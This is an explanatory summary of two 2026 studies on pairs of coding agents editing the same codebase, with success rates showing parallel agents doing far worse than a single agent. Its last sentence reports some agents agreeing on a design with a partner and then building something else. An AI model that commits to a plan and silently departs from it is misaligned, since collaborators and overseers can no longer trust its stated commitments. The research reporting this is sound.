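Agents that write software often fail to make the agreements they need, even though they can message each other in plain language and could in principle agree on anything. *CooperBench* (2026) gave each of two agents one feature to add to the same program. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25% of cases, about 50% less often than one agent that built both features.

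*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studGies a harder situation, in which two developers give separate requests to their own agents and neither agent initially knows about the other. For example, one request is to make a sorting function ignore capitalization, and the other is to let it sort in descending order. Both agents may rewrite the same line, each in a way that works alone but loses the other's change. All 155 pairs of requests in the study have a solution that satisfies both.

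Claude Opus 4.8 gave these results:

| Type of request | One agent with both requests | Two agents working in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Both change the same code in conflicting ways | 62% | 16% |
| The two parts must fit together | 86% | 57% |

When agents took turns, each starting from the other's finished work, they succeeded in about half the cases. Telling parallel agents about each other made no significant difference, and a message channel recovered only a small part of the loss while using more computation. The agents' messages usually covered the right things, such as the code they both needed to change. But some agents read the messages too late or not at all, and others agreed on a design and then built something else.
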